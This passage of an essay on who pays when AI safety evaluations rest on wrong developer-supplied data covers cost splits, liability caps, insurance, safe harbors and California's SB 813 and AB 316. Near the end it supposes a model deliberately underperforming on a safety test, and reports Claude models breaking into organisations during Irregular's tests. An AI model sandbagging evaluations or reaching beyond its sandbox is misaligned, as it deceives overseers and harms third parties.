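The first row is the hardest to defend, because the customer did nothing wrong and bears the entire loss, while the developer earned money from the sale. A customer can at least negotiate a warranty or buy insurance, but the victim of a hack can't. It would therefore be better to use the graded rule only to divide costs among suppliers, evaluators and customers, and let other law decide what a victim receives. A court could then make the developer compensate the victim in full even if the error was honest.

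The three causes are also hard to tell apart from the outside. A developer that supplied a wrong checkpoint would probably call it an honest error whatever the real cause. One answer is to treat an error as careless unless the supplier can produce a record of its checks. This would be reasonable for a large developer, which can easily keep such records, but too demanding for a volunteer.

How quickly a developer reports an error should also affect how much it owes. OpenAI warned METR about a possible bug a day after calling the Codex-Max checkpoint final. Developers have good reason to send such warnings quickly if they owe little for honest errors. A developer that discovers a mistake and stays silent should lose this protection, because it is then knowingly letting others rely on false data.

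Full recovery may still not deter deception. If a developer gains $5 million from a lie that causes $10 million of harm, and the chance of discovery is 20%, it expects to pay $2 million and so expects to profit from lying. Recovery would compensate the people who discovered the lie, but deterrence would require fines, higher damages or better detection.

### What a cap or insurance would change

The evaluator's $3 million share in the second row is more than six times its fee. If it normally made a 20% profit, or $90,000 per evaluation, it would need 34 more evaluations to earn the money back. A single claim over one careless mistake could put a small evaluator out of business.

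A contract could cap the evaluator's liability at its fee, so that it would pay $450,000 and somebody else would bear the remaining $2.55 million. The cap might not protect the evaluator if the customer sued, because the customer never agreed to it. A cap set by law could apply to everyone. Germany limits what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit, with no limit for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. That exception is important because an evaluator that knew it could never owe more than its fee might skip an expensive check.

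Insurance spreads the cost and still pays the customer. If one evaluation in 50 led to a $3 million claim, the expected cost would be $60,000 per evaluation. An insurer that added 50% for its expenses and profit would charge $90,000, or a fifth of the evaluator's $450,000 fee. The evaluator could raise its price to cover this. If one evaluation in ten led to a claim, the premium would equal the entire fee.

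Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI, because there are few past claims to learn from. An insurer would set a maximum payout, and ordinary cover wouldn't come close to paying for a catastrophe: a 30% share of a $1 billion loss would be $300 million. Insurance also weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful, unless the evaluator must pay the first part of each claim or faces higher premiums after a bad inspection.

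Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want governments that buy AI to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI-related risks. Such cover would help victims most directly, because they are most likely to sue the developer.

### Proposals to protect evaluators

A University of Tokyo study group considered the same problem in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), when Japan had no compulsory audits specifically for AI. The group points out that an auditor can take proper care and still reach the wrong conclusion, for example by giving a clean opinion on the safety of an AI system in a self-driving car that later crashes. It argues that very few people would agree to do audits if the responsibility were too heavy, and that Japan should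 consider exempting auditors from some liability or setting up an insurance system.

Insurance seems better than an exemption from liability when a mistake has hurt someone. Both keep the auditor in business, but an exemption leaves the loss with the victim or another defendant, while insurance provides money to pay the claim.

Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would protect only auditors that followed established best practices, and would have to avoid creating a "liability gap". Such a gap could easily appear in the $10 million example. If the law excused the evaluator from its $3 million share and the developer still paid only its own $7 million, the customer would be $3 million short. The law could avoid this by making the developer responsible for the evaluator's share as well.

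The condition about best practices should include verifying the data. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep its protection by perfectly following a recognised test procedure on data it had no good reason to believe.

### How California treats an audit in court

An audit can also affect what the developer owes. California's SB 813 was first written to protect developers that passed one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving developers "civil immunity" for harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified. According to a summary reproduced by CalMatters, the protection in an early version was a "rebuttable presumption". In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

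That presumption would have been risky where the developer also supplied the data. If the developer had obtained its certificate with a false assurance, the victim could have overcome the presumption only by discovering this, probably from the developer's own records.

The legislature dropped it. According to GovBuddy's text of the law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet such a standard. Mondaq says the exact meaning of the quoted phrase is unclear, but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

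The enacted rule is better because a court can ask what the audit relied on. A developer could cite a clean audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the victim could reply that the auditor had accepted the key facts without checking them. If the developer had lied to the auditor, the audit would probably hurt the developer's defence.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed SB 813 in August 2026, objecting that the bill gives undefined standards weight in lawsuits and could lead courts to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary. The second concern is plausible, since a victim's lawyer will ask why a developer didn't have an audit. Whether this is a drawback depends on how good the audits are. If most rest on unverified assurances, developers may pay for them mainly to prepare for lawsuits.

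### When the AI itself caused the harm

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq. So if a model deliberately did badly on a safety test and later hurt someone, the developer couldn't escape liability by saying that the model had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, because AB 316 keeps the usual arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

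The word "used" may also cover evaluators, since testing a model involves running it. Suppose one of the organisations that Claude models broke into during Irregular's tests sued both Anthropic and Irregular under California law. Anthropic could not blame Claude alone, and Irregular probably couldn't either, because it would probably count as having used Claude. Each could still argue that the other was more at fault for the open internet connection. The outcome might then depend on whether anyone had written down who was supposed to check that the machines were offline.

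Mondaq suggests that companies using other firms' AI should review the indemnities, warranties and liability limits in their contracts, and keep records of testing and human oversight. An evaluator could ask the developer to indemnify it against harm the model causes during a test, but the developer could reasonably refuse to cover harm caused by the evaluator's mistakes in setting up the test.

No court appears to have ruled on who should pay for wrong data in an AI safety evaluation. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements or arbitration, which usually leave no public record. The closest AI case that Mondaq discusses is from Canada, where a tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline had published the chatbot on its website and dealt with the passenger directly.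 A customer misled by an evaluation would have a harder case, because the false data would have passed through an evaluator that might have warned readers it hadn't checked the data.
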